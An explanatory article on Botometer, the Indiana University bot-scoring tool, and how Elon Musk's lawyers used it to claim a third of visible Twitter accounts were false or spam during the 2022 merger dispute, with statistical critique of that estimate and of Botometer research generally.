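# Filippo Menczer, Botometer and the bot count in Elon Musk's 2022 dispute with Twitter

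## The Twitter deal, the argument over bots, and Menczer's part in it

Filippo Menczer is a computer scientist at Indiana University Bloomington, where he directs the Observatory on Social Media (OSoMe), a research centre that studies how information and manipulation spread online. One of the centre's free tools, Botometer, scores how much a Twitter account looks like a bot, an account run at least partly by software. In August 2022, Botometer came up in a lawsuit over Elon Musk's $44 billion agreement to buy Twitter. Musk was trying to withdraw, claiming that Twitter had far more fake accounts than it admitted. His experts had produced their figures by running Twitter data through Botometer.

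Menczer studied physics in Rome, earned a doctorate in computer science and cognitive science in San Diego, and has taught at Indiana since 2003. Much of his group's work concerns social bots and astroturfing, or faking grassroots support. The group released Botometer in 2014 under the name BotOrNot. In an article that Nieman Lab (2022) ran in May 2022, Botometer's makers dated their first estimate of how common bots were on Twitter to 2017. Kai-Cheng Yang, then a doctoral student at Indiana, maintained the tool in 2022. Several remarks attributed to "Botometer's creator" are Yang's, not Menczer's.

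### From offer to purchase

Musk began buying Twitter shares in January 2022 and by early April was the largest shareholder, with about 9%. He accepted a seat on the board, changed his mind, and in mid-April offered to buy the whole company at $54.20 a share. Musk and Twitter signed a merger agreement on 25 April. Musk had skipped due diligence, the inspection of a company's books that a buyer normally makes before signing. He already knew that Twitter had bots and had promised to defeat them.

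Three days after the signing, Twitter corrected its user counts for several past quarters by less than 1% of the total because it had counted some users twice. On 6 May Musk met Twitter's executives and asked, among other things, how they knew that fewer than 5% of their daily users were fake. On 13 May he tweeted that the deal was "on hold" until he had details on that figure. Two hours later he tweeted that he was still committed to the deal. On 16 May Parag Agrawal, Twitter's chief executive, explained in 13 tweets how the company estimated the figure, and Musk replied with a poop emoji (Fortune, 2022). The next day Musk wrote that the purchase could not go forward until Agrawal proved the number. He also asked his followers on Twitter whether anyone's experience matched the claim that over 95% of daily users were "real, unique humans" (Fortune, 2022).

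The two sides then argued over data for weeks. Musk's side asked for the Firehose, Twitter's full stream of public activity, and complained that the first data set it got in June was a partial substitute. Twitter agreed that this was not the Firehose but said that both sides had settled on it. On 8 July Musk declared the deal terminated. Twitter sued on 12 July in the Delaware Court of Chancery, which specialises in corporate disputes, and asked the court to make him complete the purchase. His lawyers wanted the trial in February 2023. In a filing that appears in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Twitter vs. Musk* (2022), they argued that the spam question alone would mean sifting through hundreds of billions of actions on the platform. The judge, Kathaleen McCormick, set the trial for October 2022.

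Musk's lawyers filed a countersuit under seal on 29 July, and it became public on 4–5 August along with Twitter's answer. The countersuit included the claim that a third of Twitter's visible accounts might be false or spam. *Twitter v. Musk* (2022), from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, reproduces each allegation with Twitter's response beneath it.

The Delaware case never came to trial. On 3 October Musk's lawyers told Twitter that he would buy the company at the original price, and the deal closed on 27 October, so McCormick never had to decide how many accounts were fake.

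Musk's May tweets did reach a jury, but in a different case. Investors who had sold Twitter shares at depressed prices sued him for fraud, and on 20 March 2026 a federal jury found him liable for the tweets of 13 and 17 May. According to Claims Journal's *Elon Musk's Bid to Set Aside Twitter Fraud Verdict Rejected* (2026), Judge Charles Breyer upheld the verdict on the first tweet that July. He cleared Musk over the second because the market had not reacted to it. Breyer wrote that a jury could conclude that Musk "used bots as a pretext" to get out of the deal. On 23 November 2026 Musk asked a federal appeals court to reverse the verdict. He argued that nothing tied the fall in the share price to a false statement in his tweet, according to The News International's *Elon Musk takes Twitter fraud verdict fight to US appeals court* (2026). The investors' case is about what Musk told them and,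 like the Delaware case, does not settle how many bots Twitter had.

### How Twitter arrived at "fewer than 5%"

Twitter's figure was a share of its monetizable daily active users (mDAU), which made it narrower than it sounded in the tweets. Twitter defined mDAU as the people, organisations and other accounts that logged in on a given day through its website, an app able to show advertisements, or a paid Twitter product. The average was 217 million in the last quarter of 2021, so 5% would be just under 11 million accounts. Twitter made no claim about the share of fakes among all accounts on the platform.

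The 5% estimate also excluded the fake accounts that Twitter caught. The company said that it typically removed more than a million spam accounts a day, during sign-up or shortly after, and that it locked millions more each week when they failed a test such as a CAPTCHA or phone verification. To estimate how many fakes remained, Twitter drew about 100 accounts a day at random from those it had counted in mDAU, or about 9,000 a quarter. More than one human reviewer judged each account, using public information and private data that only Twitter held, such as the IP address, phone number and location. Agrawal argued in May that outsiders could not repeat the exercise without that private data. In its annual report, Twitter said that it had "applied significant judgment" and that the real number could be higher.

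Musk's lawyers stressed that the 100 accounts were less than 0.00005% of daily users, and wrote, "No automation, no AI, no machine learning." Twitter replied that judging a sample by its size relative to the population is "an elementary statistical error".

Twitter was right on this point. If a share *p* of the population is fake and reviewers check a random sample of *n* accounts, the standard error of their estimate (its typical distance from the truth through chance alone) is about $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. The size of the population matters only through a correction that is negligible when the population is vastly larger than the sample, as it is here. With *p* at 5% and *n* at 9,000, the standard error is 0.23 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of about half a point either way. One day's 100 accounts would have a margin of more than four points and would be close to useless alone,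 but Twitter was not reporting daily figures. If 10% of mDAU had been fake, reviewers with perfect judgement would have expected to find about 900 fakes in a quarter's sample, give or take 30 or so, and would practically never have found fewer than 450.

That assumes perfect judgement, though. A bigger sample reduces chance error but doesn't correct for reviewers who make the same mistake every time. If 8% of accounts were fake and reviewers recognised only half of them, they would report 4%, even with a sample of nine million. Musk's better objection was therefore about the criteria. His lawyers said that Twitter's executives could not explain what standard the reviewers applied beyond gut judgement, and that a six-page memorandum from the company left out how many warning signs made an account spam and how Twitter tested the process. Twitter answered that it had explained its criteria and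 handed over the reviewers' verdicts on individual accounts. It also noted that machine learning, which Musk's side presented as the modern alternative, needs human judgements for training and calibration. That is true, but it doesn't show how often Twitter's reviewers were wrong.

The two sides also argued over accounts that Twitter suspended partway through a quarter. Musk's lawyers found over 14 million of these in the mDAU data for the first quarter of 2022 and treated them as hidden fakes. Twitter replied that quarterly mDAU is the mean of the daily counts, so an account that logs in on three days out of 90 before its suspension adds a thirtieth of an account to the quarterly figure. By Twitter's reckoning, the 14 million added less than one million to an average of 229 million, which would mean that they were counted on about six days or fewer each, on average. Twitter also said that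 it suspended accounts for many reasons besides spam. Musk's lawyers countered that 4.7 million of the accounts suspended in the last quarter of 2021 had also been counted the quarter before, so some had evidently lasted much longer than a few days.

Musk's lawyers thought Twitter should have sent users an email or text message with a CAPTCHA. This would be more objective than a reviewer's opinion, but it tests whether a person is at the keyboard, which is not what Twitter was counting.

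### Bots, spam accounts and fake accounts

Throughout the dispute, people used "bot", "spam account" and "fake account" interchangeably. The categories overlap, but an account can belong to any one of them without belonging to the others.

Whether an account is a bot depends on how it operates. An account that posts the weather forecast every morning, or reports earthquakes as they happen, is a bot if no person writes the posts. Twitter's rules allowed such accounts, and the company called them "often helpful". Twitter left them out of its count because it counted false or spam accounts, not all bots.

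Twitter defined spam by behaviour, as unsolicited, repeated actions that harm other people's experience and generally aim to draw attention to an account, site, product or idea. Software can do this very efficiently, but a person can also do it by hand, for example by pasting the same cryptocurrency scam under the tweets of one celebrity after another. Twitter noted in its Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance filing that human beings also commit spam violations, and that they see advertisements like anyone else. A real person's legitimate account can also become a spam account if a thief takes it over and uses it to send scam links.

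A fake account misrepresents who runs it. Someone who invents a person, steals a profile photograph and writes every post by hand has made a fake account that is not a bot. If they post rarely and politely, the account may not be spam in the ordinary sense either, although Twitter grouped fake and spam accounts in a single category, "false or spam" accounts.

These differences matter more because outsiders cannot tell which account is which. In tweets quoted by the Columbia Journalism Review, Agrawal said that an account with a first name, a string of numbers and no profile picture might look like a bot but belong to a real person, while some of the most dangerous spam accounts "look totally legitimate". He had an interest in saying so, since it left Twitter as the only judge of its own numbers, but the observation is still correct. Anyone who uses a count of bots to estimate the number of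 false or spam accounts wrongly includes weather bots and misses scams run by hand. These errors push the estimate in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

The estimate also depends on which accounts are counted. In the same weeks, as the Columbia Journalism Review recounted, the monitoring company SparkToro estimated that more than 70% of Musk's followers appeared to be fake, and Newsweek used SparkToro's assessment to report a figure of nearly 50% for Joe Biden's. Followers of the most famous accounts are an unusual group, and neither number, even if correct, contradicts a figure of under 5% for everyone who logs in on a given day.

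### Why the count mattered in court

The merger agreement did not mention bots, spam or fake accounts, so Musk could not withdraw from the deal just by showing that Twitter had a lot of them. His lawyers had to rely on a general clause in which Twitter promised that its filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, contained no untrue statement of a material fact. Those filings included the 5% estimate.

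To get out of the deal, Musk therefore had to show both that the filing was false and that the error had a "material adverse effect", which the agreement defined as serious harm, actual or reasonably expected, to Twitter's business, finances or results. Twitter had worded the filing carefully. It said that the company had reviewed a sample and estimated the share at less than 5%, and it warned that the estimate could be too low. Twitter argued that someone else's higher estimate did not make this untrue, especially one that measured a different population by a different standard. Musk's lawyers argued that the error would cause such harm because advertisers pay to reach people and would spend their money elsewhere if they learned that many users were not real. They added that his bankers had based the $54.20 price on mDAU growth, and that his plan to sell subscriptions needed real people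 to buy them.

Musk had other arguments that did not require him to prove both a false statement and a material adverse effect. He accused Twitter of withholding information it had promised to supply and of dismissing senior staff without his consent, and the agreement did not require a material adverse effect for breaches of that kind. He also alleged fraud, which could have undone the contract if proved. But the fraud claim still required a false statement, and the complaint about withheld information had force mainly if Twitter had something to hide. Much of the case therefore depended on the bot count. When Musk gave in that October, press accounts attributed this to his team's worry that they could not prove a material adverse effect.

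In July, with the countersuit due, Musk's lawyers had Twitter's estimate and a list of complaints about how Twitter had made it, but no figure of their own. They had a week of Firehose data, though not the private data that Twitter's reviewers used, and Botometer was free for anyone to use.

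## How the countersuit reached one third and ten percent

Musk's experts took Firehose data from the first week of July 2022, ran visible accounts through Botometer and concluded that 33% of them were false or spam. Musk's lawyers then used that result to claim that at least 10% of mDAU, the population in Twitter's own filing, were false or spam, double Twitter's upper limit. Both figures come from the countersuit, formally *Defendants' Verified Counterclaims, Answer, and Affirmative Defenses to Plaintiff's Verified Complaint* (2022), where the lawyers explained the method in a few paragraphs and three footnotes.

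The lawyers' wording was inconsistent. In paragraph 13 they wrote that a third of visible accounts "may have been" false or spam, but in paragraph 117 they wrote, without that qualification, that such accounts "accounted for 33%". In paragraph 151 they argued that Twitter's figure was so far off that it "cannot have been the result of a good-faith process". Yet their first footnote had warned that the experts' results were preliminary and might change.

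### What the lawyers disclosed about the method

Paragraphs 13 and 117 give the 33% figure without naming the tool. The lawyers called it a "publicly available machine learning algorithm" in one and a "spam detection model" in the other. They named Botometer in footnote 16 and defended its credibility by saying that DARPA, the US military's research agency, had supported its early development, that the academics behind it had improved it over eight years, and that one of the academics' papers had more than 1,000 citations.

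These are decent reasons to think Botometer is serious research, but they have little to do with whether it can measure the share of false or spam accounts on Twitter. Botometer scores how automated an account looks, so "spam detection model" is the wrong description.

In the same footnote, the lawyers called the analysis "constrained" by limited data and time. They wrote that the experts were still working and expected to present updated estimates at trial, once Twitter handed over the private data that its reviewers used. Twitter had told Musk's side on 20 June that the Firehose would be "insufficient to perform the spam analysis" without that data. Both sides accepted that the data fell short but disagreed about who was to blame.

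The lawyers did not say in these paragraphs how many accounts the experts had scored, how the experts had chosen those accounts, or what score made an account false or spam. Without those details, nobody outside Musk's team could repeat the calculation.

### From 33% of visible accounts to 10% of mDAU

Musk's lawyers put visible accounts at about 30% of mDAU. The other 70% log in but do not publicly tweet, retweet or like anything, so they do not appear in the Firehose. The lawyers assumed that all of these invisible accounts were genuine, which they called "as conservative as mathematically possible". Applying the one-third figure to the visible accounts alone gives 0.33 × 0.30 = 0.099, or about 10% of mDAU.

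The lawyers then converted the percentages into numbers of accounts. Five percent of the 217 million mDAU in Twitter's filing is 10.85 million, and 9.9% is 21.5 million, which they gave as "more than 20 million". This compares a week in July 2022 with a filing about the end of 2021. Using the 238 million mDAU that Twitter reported for the second quarter of 2022 would raise the two numbers to 11.9 million and 23.6 million without changing their ratio. But the share of spam could have changed between the end of 2021 and July, so a high share in July would not prove the earlier estimate wrong.

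Whether 10% is really a floor depends on what went into the multiplication. Write $v$ for the visible share of mDAU, $s_v$ for the share of false or spam accounts among those visible users, and $s_i$ for the share among the invisible ones. The prevalence in mDAU is then

$$P = v\,s_v + (1-v)\,s_i$$

Setting $s_i$ to zero gives the lowest possible value, $v\,s_v$. The algebra is correct, and the choice of zero probably favours Twitter, because some invisible accounts are surely fake. An account that exists only to pad other people's follower counts doesn't need to tweet or like anything.

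In the formula, $s_v$ is the true share of false or spam accounts among visible accounts *inside mDAU*, but Musk's experts had the share of accounts in the Firehose that they had classed as false or spam using Botometer. The lawyers' cautious assumption covers only the invisible accounts, so it does not correct any error in the 33%.

If half the accounts the experts flagged were ordinary people or permitted bots, the calculation would no longer contradict Twitter. With $v$ at 30%, the floor drops to 5% when $s_v$ is 16.7%, about half of what the experts reported.

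A mismatch between the Firehose and mDAU could have the same effect even if Botometer made no mistakes. A program posting through a route that Twitter excluded from mDAU can appear in the Firehose without being counted in mDAU, so automation is probably more common among visible accounts outside mDAU than among those inside it. Suppose, for illustration, that a quarter of the accounts in the Firehose were outside mDAU and that 80% of those were false or spam. They would account for 20 of the 33 percentage points. The remaining 13 points would come from the other three quarters of accounts, which would put $s_v$ at about 17% and the floor at 5.2%.

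The experts also worked from a week of data, whereas mDAU is a daily average. An account that tweets on one day out of seven counts as a whole account on a weekly list but adds only a seventh of an account to a daily average. If bots tweet on more days than people do, a weekly list understates their share on a typical day, which would help Musk's case. The lawyers didn't say whether the experts had adjusted for this.

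Musk's lawyers also estimated that false or spam accounts "may have comprised approximately 14%" of the mDAU that saw any advertisements. They cited Twitter's advertising data but did not show their calculation. Elsewhere in the countersuit they put the share of mDAU that saw no advertisements at 29%, and dividing 10% by the remaining 71% gives 14%. If they got the figure this way, they assumed that every false or spam account saw advertisements. This assumption is incautious, since any such account that saw none would lower the 14%.

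### Twitter's reply

Twitter dismissed the estimate as the result of "running the wrong data through a generic web tool". In its reply, which the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance reproduced, the company objected to the data, the definition and the lack of a cut-off.

Twitter said that the Firehose leaves out most of the accounts in mDAU and includes many that are not in mDAU. The first objection does little to weaken the 10% figure, because Musk's lawyers had already treated all the missing accounts as genuine. The second is much stronger, because nothing in the calculation removes the outside accounts. But Twitter did not say how many there were, so a reader of the two filings cannot tell how much lower the figure should be.

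Twitter's second objection was that Botometer "does not even purport to apply Twitter's definition of a false or spam account". The company quoted the tool's own description, in which a high score indicates a likely bot and a low score a likely human, and the warning on Botometer's website that "Bot detection is a hard task". Twitter was right about the definition, and Musk's lawyers offered no method for converting a share of likely bots into a share of false or spam accounts.

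Botometer also produces a score, so somebody has to choose the threshold above which an account counts as a bot. Moving that threshold can change the resulting percentage a great deal. Musk's lawyers had not said what threshold their experts used, and Twitter called the 33% "unverifiable" for that reason. Musk's lawyers had made much the same complaint about Twitter's reviewers, and neither side had published the rule behind its percentage.

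### Musk's own Botometer score

Twitter also pointed out that Botometer had "earlier this year designated Musk himself as highly likely to be a bot". Twitter's evidence was a May 2022 report by the technology news site Protocol that the tool had scored Musk's account 4 out of 5.

That score was out of date by the time Twitter filed its reply. Duffy's *Elon Musk cited this tool in his bot dispute with Twitter* (2022), published by CNN that August, reported that Botometer had rated Musk at about 1 out of 5 since at least June. The tool's display showed him tweeting fairly evenly through the week and at hours that fit a human schedule. Duffy presented this as contradicting Twitter, but the two reports cover different months, so both could be accurate. Twitter's statement referred to "earlier this year" and left out the more recent score, which suggested that Musk was human.

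Botometer's mistake about Musk's own account is weak evidence about the 33%, because any tool of this kind gets some accounts wrong and one famous mistake does not show how common mistakes are. It does show why the missing cut-off mattered. If Musk's experts had counted every account scoring above 3 as a bot, they would have counted Musk's account as a bot in May but not in June.

### The analysis promised for trial

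Musk's side got much of the private data it wanted. On 25 August McCormick, the Delaware judge, ordered Twitter to produce a "historical snapshot" of the roughly 9,000 accounts that its reviewers had checked for the last quarter of 2021. McCormick (2022) recounted in *Twitter, Inc. v. Elon R. Musk et al*, a letter to both sides' lawyers, that Twitter said more than fifty people had worked on gathering hundreds of gigabytes of data. Twitter handed the data over on 9 and 13 September and added another 900 gigabytes a week later, including 15 million data points linking accounts to the internet addresses they had used.

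This was much more useful than a week of the Firehose because Musk's experts could now look at the same accounts as Twitter's reviewers, all of them inside mDAU, and check how often the reviewers had been wrong. They would not have needed Botometer or the 30% conversion. The two sides were still arguing over "Guano Notes", an internal application that recorded past action against accounts. Twitter maintained that its reviewers had not been told to consider those records. McCormick admitted that she did not "totally comprehend" why they mattered and postponed the question to a hearing on 27 September.

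At that hearing, Twitter lawyer Bradley Wilson disclosed lower estimates from two data scientists working for Musk, whose documents put fake accounts at 5.3% and 11% in early July (Hals, 2022, *Twitter lawyer tells court Musk has not backed up claims*). Business Insider attributed the 5.3% estimate to the firm CounterAction and the 11% estimate to Cyabra. Twitter said the firms had reported to Musk the day before he sent the letter terminating the deal, in which he claimed that the true share was "wildly higher" than 5%. Wilson told McCormick that none of the analyses "remotely supported" that letter.

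The lawyer's "remotely" was an overstatement, since 11% is more than double Twitter's limit and close to the 10% minimum that Musk's lawyers gave in the countersuit three weeks later. But 5.3% is hardly different from what Twitter had told investors. The press reports describe both figures as shares of fake accounts on the platform, without saying whether that meant mDAU, so they can't be compared directly with either the 33% or the 10%. Still, two firms working for Musk at the same time produced estimates that differed by a factor of two, and his lawyers then told the court that the true figure was at least about as high as the larger one.

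Musk gave in within a week of the hearing. McCormick gave the two sides until 28 October to close the deal or face trial, KVIA reported. They met the deadline, so the updated estimates promised in footnote 16 never came before her. Musk's lawyers have since stressed that he went ahead only after the court had made Twitter produce its data. The data may have undercut his case, but it is also possible that his experts found more spam than Twitter reported and his lawyers still doubted they could prove a material adverse effect.

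### The investors' trial in 2026

The investors' fraud case against Musk went to trial in San Francisco in March 2026, and much of the trial concerned his claims about bots, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The jury found him liable for two of his May 2022 tweets but rejected the investors' broader claim that he had run a scheme to defraud them, according to The D&O Diary's *Jury in Rare Securities Suit Trial Finds Musk Misled Twitter Investors* (2026). The jury set losses per share for each day but no overall total. The investors estimate that damages could reach $2.6 billion, according to The Next Web's *Judge upholds the verdict that Musk defrauded Twitter investors*, though Musk's appeal is still pending.

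Musk made the statements at issue more than two months before the countersuit, and the figure he gave was 20%, not 33%. On 16 May he said that "probably 20 percent" of Twitter's users were spam or fake accounts, and he repeated the figure in a tweet the next day. In *Defendant's Motion for Judgment as a Matter of Law* (2026), his lawyers Spiro, Lifrak, Broome and colleagues traced it to SparkToro, which on 15 May had estimated that 19.42% of visible active users were spam or fake accounts. The figure did not come from Botometer. The jury did not hold Musk liable for the remark of 16 May, but that verdict does not establish that 20% was correct.

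SparkToro's figure, like the 33%, described visible accounts. Applying the countersuit's conversion to it gives 0.194 × 0.30, or just under 6% of mDAU, slightly above Twitter's limit. Musk's lawyers made the conversion in 2022, but Musk did not make it on the witness stand. When the investors' lawyer suggested that he was using the "wrong denominator", he answered that he was "using the number that people can experience".

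In the *Order on Post-Trial Motions* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Judge Breyer treated that exchange as evidence against Musk. Musk had testified that he knew Twitter's percentage was a share of mDAU, and that most people in mDAU left no public trace. Breyer wrote that a jury could therefore conclude Musk knew he was misrepresenting the problem when he compared the bots he could see with Twitter's 5%.

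The first tweet was false because Musk announced that the deal was on hold when it was not, so Breyer did not have to decide what percentage of accounts were fake. One of Musk's own bankers testified that nobody had ever told her team to stop work. Determining the percentage would have required expert evidence, and Musk called no expert witnesses.

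## How Botometer works and why its scores do not give a platform-wide count

Botometer is a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new cases. Yang, Ferrara and Menczer wrote *Botometer 101* (2022) as a tutorial for social scientists and revised it in August 2022. It explains how Botometer worked at the time of the dispute and why counting high scores is not enough to find the share of bots on Twitter.

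### From an account to a score

To score an account, Botometer fetches its profile, its 200 most recent tweets and tweets that mention it. The program then computes more than 1,000 features, which are numbers describing the account. Some come from the profile, such as the account's age and the length of its screen name. Others describe when it tweets, which accounts it interacts with, how many nouns and verbs it uses, and how emotional its language is.

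Botometer then compares these numbers with those of accounts already labelled as human or bot. It uses random forests, which are large collections of rules that a computer derives from the labelled accounts. Each rule checks some of the features and votes for "bot" or "human", and the votes produce a score between 0 and 1. Version 4, the current one in 2022, combines the results of separate forests for humans and for each type of bot, such as spammers or fake followers. The website shows the score on a scale from 0 to 5.

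A high score therefore means that an account resembles the bots in the training data, which is not a representative sample of Twitter accounts. The data contains about 37,600 bots and 26,400 humans. Almost half of the bots come from a single set of spam accounts that posted links to pornographic sites, and the humans include nearly 6,000 celebrities. Researchers labelled many of the other accounts by hand, without an agreed definition of a bot. Yang and colleagues acknowledged that even experienced researchers struggle to tell whether some accounts are bots or humans.

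On accounts from this collection that were held back from training, Botometer gave a randomly chosen bot a higher score than a randomly chosen human 99% of the time. But Yang and colleagues warned that accuracy may fall for accounts unlike those in the training data, for languages other than English, and for accounts with little recent activity.

Scoring is also slow. Twitter's limits allowed about 43,200 accounts a day for each access key, so scoring the roughly 71 million visible accounts implied by the countersuit's 30% would have taken more than four years with one key. BotometerLite, a faster model, could score up to 8.6 million accounts a day because it uses only profile data, though it may be less accurate. Scoring a random sample would avoid the delay, but the estimate would then also depend on the sampling method.

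### What a score means

An account with a raw score of 0.7 looks more like a bot than one with a score of 0.3, but the score does not mean that it has a 70% chance of being a bot. Users kept reading the scores as probabilities, so Botometer's makers changed the display to the 0–5 scale.

Botometer also gives a probability, the Complete Automation Probability (CAP), which estimates how likely it is that an account with a given score *or higher* is automated. In Yang and colleagues' example, a score of 4.8 out of 5 has a CAP of 90%, so one in ten accounts with that score or higher would be human. They call this a false positive rate of 10%, but it is the share of flagged accounts that are human, which can be very different from the share of human accounts that Botometer flags.

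To calculate the CAP, Botometer has to assume how common bots are, because if bots are rare, even a small fraction of humans with high scores can outnumber the bots. Botometer's makers assumed that 15% of accounts were bots, according to *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (Gallwitz and Kreil, 2022). Anyone who used the CAP to estimate how common bots are would therefore be relying on an assumed answer to that same question.

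Counting bots also requires a threshold, and Yang and colleagues did not recommend a universal one. They wrote that researchers most often use 0.5, but some use 0.7 or 0.8. They advised users to label a batch of accounts from their own data by hand and choose the threshold that works best on those. Pew Research Center's *Bots in the Twittersphere* (2018) used this approach and found that a threshold near 0.43 was the most accurate on 206 hand-coded accounts. For users who cannot label accounts, Yang and colleagues suggested repeating the analysis at several thresholds to see whether the result holds.

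Changing the threshold for counting an account as a likely bot can reverse a comparison even when the scores stay the same. Yang and colleagues collected 2,000 tweets about Apple's shares and 2,000 about each of two cryptocurrencies. At a threshold of 0.5, likely bots had posted a larger share of the cryptocurrency tweets than of the Apple tweets. At 0.7 the order reversed, because many of the cryptocurrency scores were around 0.6 while more of the Apple scores were close to 1.

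An account's score also changes as it posts new tweets, as Musk's did. Yang and colleagues therefore preferred to compare the full range of scores between large groups of accounts. This can show that one conversation has more bot-like accounts than another without an exact count of the bots in either.

### From flagged accounts to prevalence

Even a well-chosen threshold leaves errors in both directions, and it is possible to correct for them if their size is known. Let *q* be the share of accounts that score above the threshold and *p* the share that really are bots. *Sensitivity* is the share of bots that score above the threshold, and *specificity* is the share of humans that score below it. The flagged accounts are the bots that the tool catches plus the humans that it wrongly flags:

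$$q = p \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-p)(1-\text{specificity})$$

Solving for *p* gives

$$p = \frac{q + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

If *q* is the countersuit's 33% and Botometer catches 90% of bots, a specificity of 95% makes *p* about 33% too, because the missed bots and the wrongly flagged humans nearly cancel out. At 80% specificity, *p* falls to about 19%, and at 75% it is about 12%. Multiplying these values of *p* by 0.30, as Musk's lawyers did, gives about 10%, 6% and 4% of mDAU. These error rates are illustrative because the countersuit gave none.

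With the same sensitivity, a specificity of 78% would lower the result to Twitter's 5%. At a specificity of 67%, Botometer would flag a third of all humans, and the entire 33% could be false positives. The errors could also have made the share of bots look too low. If specificity were 95% but Botometer caught only 70% of bots, the true share among visible accounts would be 43%. In every case, *p* is the share of accounts that are bots, not the share that are false or spam.

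Real tests do not settle which error rates to use. Ferrara (2022), in *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization*, reproduced the results of a test by Adel Alipour, Orji and Zincir-Heywood with a threshold of 0.5. Four of the test's data sets contained both bots and humans. The last two columns below apply the formula to the countersuit's 33%, as if its experts had used the same threshold.

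| Accounts tested | Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected share of visible accounts | Share of mDAU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians and known bots | 87% | 75% | 13% | 4% |
| Accounts that users had reported as wrongly scored | 82% | 81% | 22% | 7% |
| Accounts that retweeted Italian tweets | 80% | 65% | below 0% | impossible |
| Accounts in the networks of well-known users (TwiBot-20) | 30% | 78% | above 100% | impossible |

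The impossible results show that those error rates are wrong for the accounts in the countersuit's sample. In the last row, Botometer flagged 30% of bots and 22% of humans, so a high score barely distinguished them, and dividing by such a small difference can give impossible results. The other three sets were part of Botometer's training data, so its results on them probably look better than they would on new accounts.

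Correcting a Botometer count properly would require measuring the tool's error rates, at the same threshold, on a random sample of the accounts being counted. People would have to label that sample by hand, and those labels alone would be enough to estimate the share of bots. Botometer could make the estimate more precise, but most of the evidence would come from the human reviewers, and their mistakes would affect the result, as in Twitter's own estimate.

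### The 2017 estimate of 9–15%

Menczer's own group had once published a bot percentage based on Botometer. *Online Human-Bot Interactions* (Varol, Ferrara, Menczer and colleagues, 2017) estimated that between 9% and 15% of active English-language Twitter accounts were bots. This looks like the kind of count Musk's experts attempted five years later.

The group followed a stream of about 10% of public tweets for three months from October 2015. They kept about 14 million English-language accounts that had at least 200 tweets in total and at least 90 during those three months. To test and retrain the classifier, they and four volunteers labelled 3,000 of these accounts by hand, 300 from each tenth of the score scale. When two people labelled the same account, they agreed 75% of the time.

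They then chose the threshold that gave the fewest errors on labelled accounts and counted every account scoring above it as a bot. Training the classifier only on an older collection of simple bots gave a share of 9%. Training it only on the newly labelled accounts, which included subtler bots, gave 15%. The range therefore shows how much the estimate changed with the training data and is not a margin of error. The group did not correct the counts for misclassified accounts.

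That omission matters because the group measured a false positive rate of 15% on their labelled data, and that rate would produce a 15% "bot" share in a population with no bots. The rate on Twitter was probably lower, because sampling evenly across the score scale gives too much weight to ambiguous accounts. But the published figures don't show how much lower, so the 2017 estimate shares a weakness with the countersuit's. The group was much more open about its method, though, and explained how it chose the accounts and the threshold.

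The estimate supports only the claim that, by this classifier's standard, roughly one in ten busy English-language accounts looked automated in late 2015. It does not measure spam or the share of bots in mDAU. If bots tweet more than people do, requiring a minimum of one tweet a day also raises their share in the sample. Varol and colleagues thought that even 15% could be too low, since sophisticated bots might have fooled the people labelling them.

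During the lawsuit, Onur Varol, the 2017 paper's first author, argued in *Should we agree to disagree about Twitter's bot problem?* (2022) that any percentage depends on what counts as a bot, how researchers detect bots and which accounts they include. Some bots only follow one another and never tweet, so outsiders collecting tweets will not see them. Only Twitter has a record of every account.

Ferrara, a trial expert on spam and false accounts in the Delaware case, was more confident. In the 2022 survey, Ferrara put the average across earlier studies at about 12.5% of all Twitter accounts and called the estimates "reliable and robust". That claim is too strong, because some of the studies looked only at people discussing an election or sharing leaked campaign documents, and averaging them does not produce a figure for the whole platform. Ferrara also described the result as the share of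 accounts engaged in spam as Twitter defined it, although most of the studies had counted bots.

### Do Botometer studies mostly count people?

In July 2022, Gallwitz and Kreil argued that bot studies based on Botometer had mostly counted false positives, and that the tool was useless for estimating how common bots are.

Part of their case came from running Botometer on accounts already known to be human or automated. In April 2018 it scored 47% of the members of the US Congress on Twitter above the halfway mark. A year later that had dropped to 0.4%, which they suggested might be because Botometer's makers had added these politicians to the training data. In May 2019 the tool still flagged 12% of Nobel laureates and nearly 36% of the staff of the German news agency dpa. It also missed about 61% of the declared bots listed by the website Botwiki. In the 2022 test that Ferrara reproduced,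 Botometer detected 99% of a Botwiki set, but by then its makers had trained it on Botwiki accounts.

Gallwitz and Kreil also repeated an earlier Botometer analysis of the followers of German political parties, which had put the bot share at 9.9% during the 2017 election. In May 2019, the same threshold of 3.8 out of 5 gave 51.8%. They picked 109 of the flagged accounts at regular intervals from a list sorted by score, read their tweets and looked for signs of automation. They judged that none of the 109 was a bot, and more than a fifth had tweeted only once.

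Their other sample came from a study of tweets about vaccines, in which Botometer had flagged 3.8% of about five million accounts. Of the 121 flagged accounts they could examine, 116 showed no sign of automation. Many belonged to doctors, researchers and health organisations. The other five used some automation, such as a feed of science jobs, but none spread anti-vaccine messages.

Gallwitz and Kreil checked only flagged accounts, so their samples cannot show how many bots Botometer missed. If nearly all the accounts in both studies belonged to humans, Botometer's specificity was about 96% among people tweeting about vaccines but only about 48% among the German parties' followers, even though the second study used a stricter threshold. The difference probably comes from inactive accounts, which were common among the followers. The countersuit's visible accounts had all been publicly active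 that week, but some only liked tweets and might have had few tweets of their own for Botometer to analyse.

They also objected on theoretical grounds, arguing that moving the threshold amounts to changing the assumed share of bots. Researchers who expect many bots can therefore choose a threshold that produces a high count, which they called circular reasoning. This objection applies to simple counts of high scores, but it does not rule out an estimate corrected with error rates from a hand-labelled random sample. Their conclusion that tools like Botometer have almost no value for this purpose is therefore too strong.

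### The replies from Botometer's makers

In *Botometer 101*, Yang and colleagues accused unnamed critics of picking small groups with high error rates to dismiss the whole field. Yang and Menczer later joined four other researchers in a fuller reply that named Gallwitz and Kreil, *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (Cresci et al., 2023). They objected that public figures are a poor test because social media teams often run their accounts. They also said Gallwitz and Kreil had shifted definitions, for example by treating accounts that automatically post news headlines as human. Botometer counts partly automated accounts as bots, so labelling them as human makes its false positive rate look higher.

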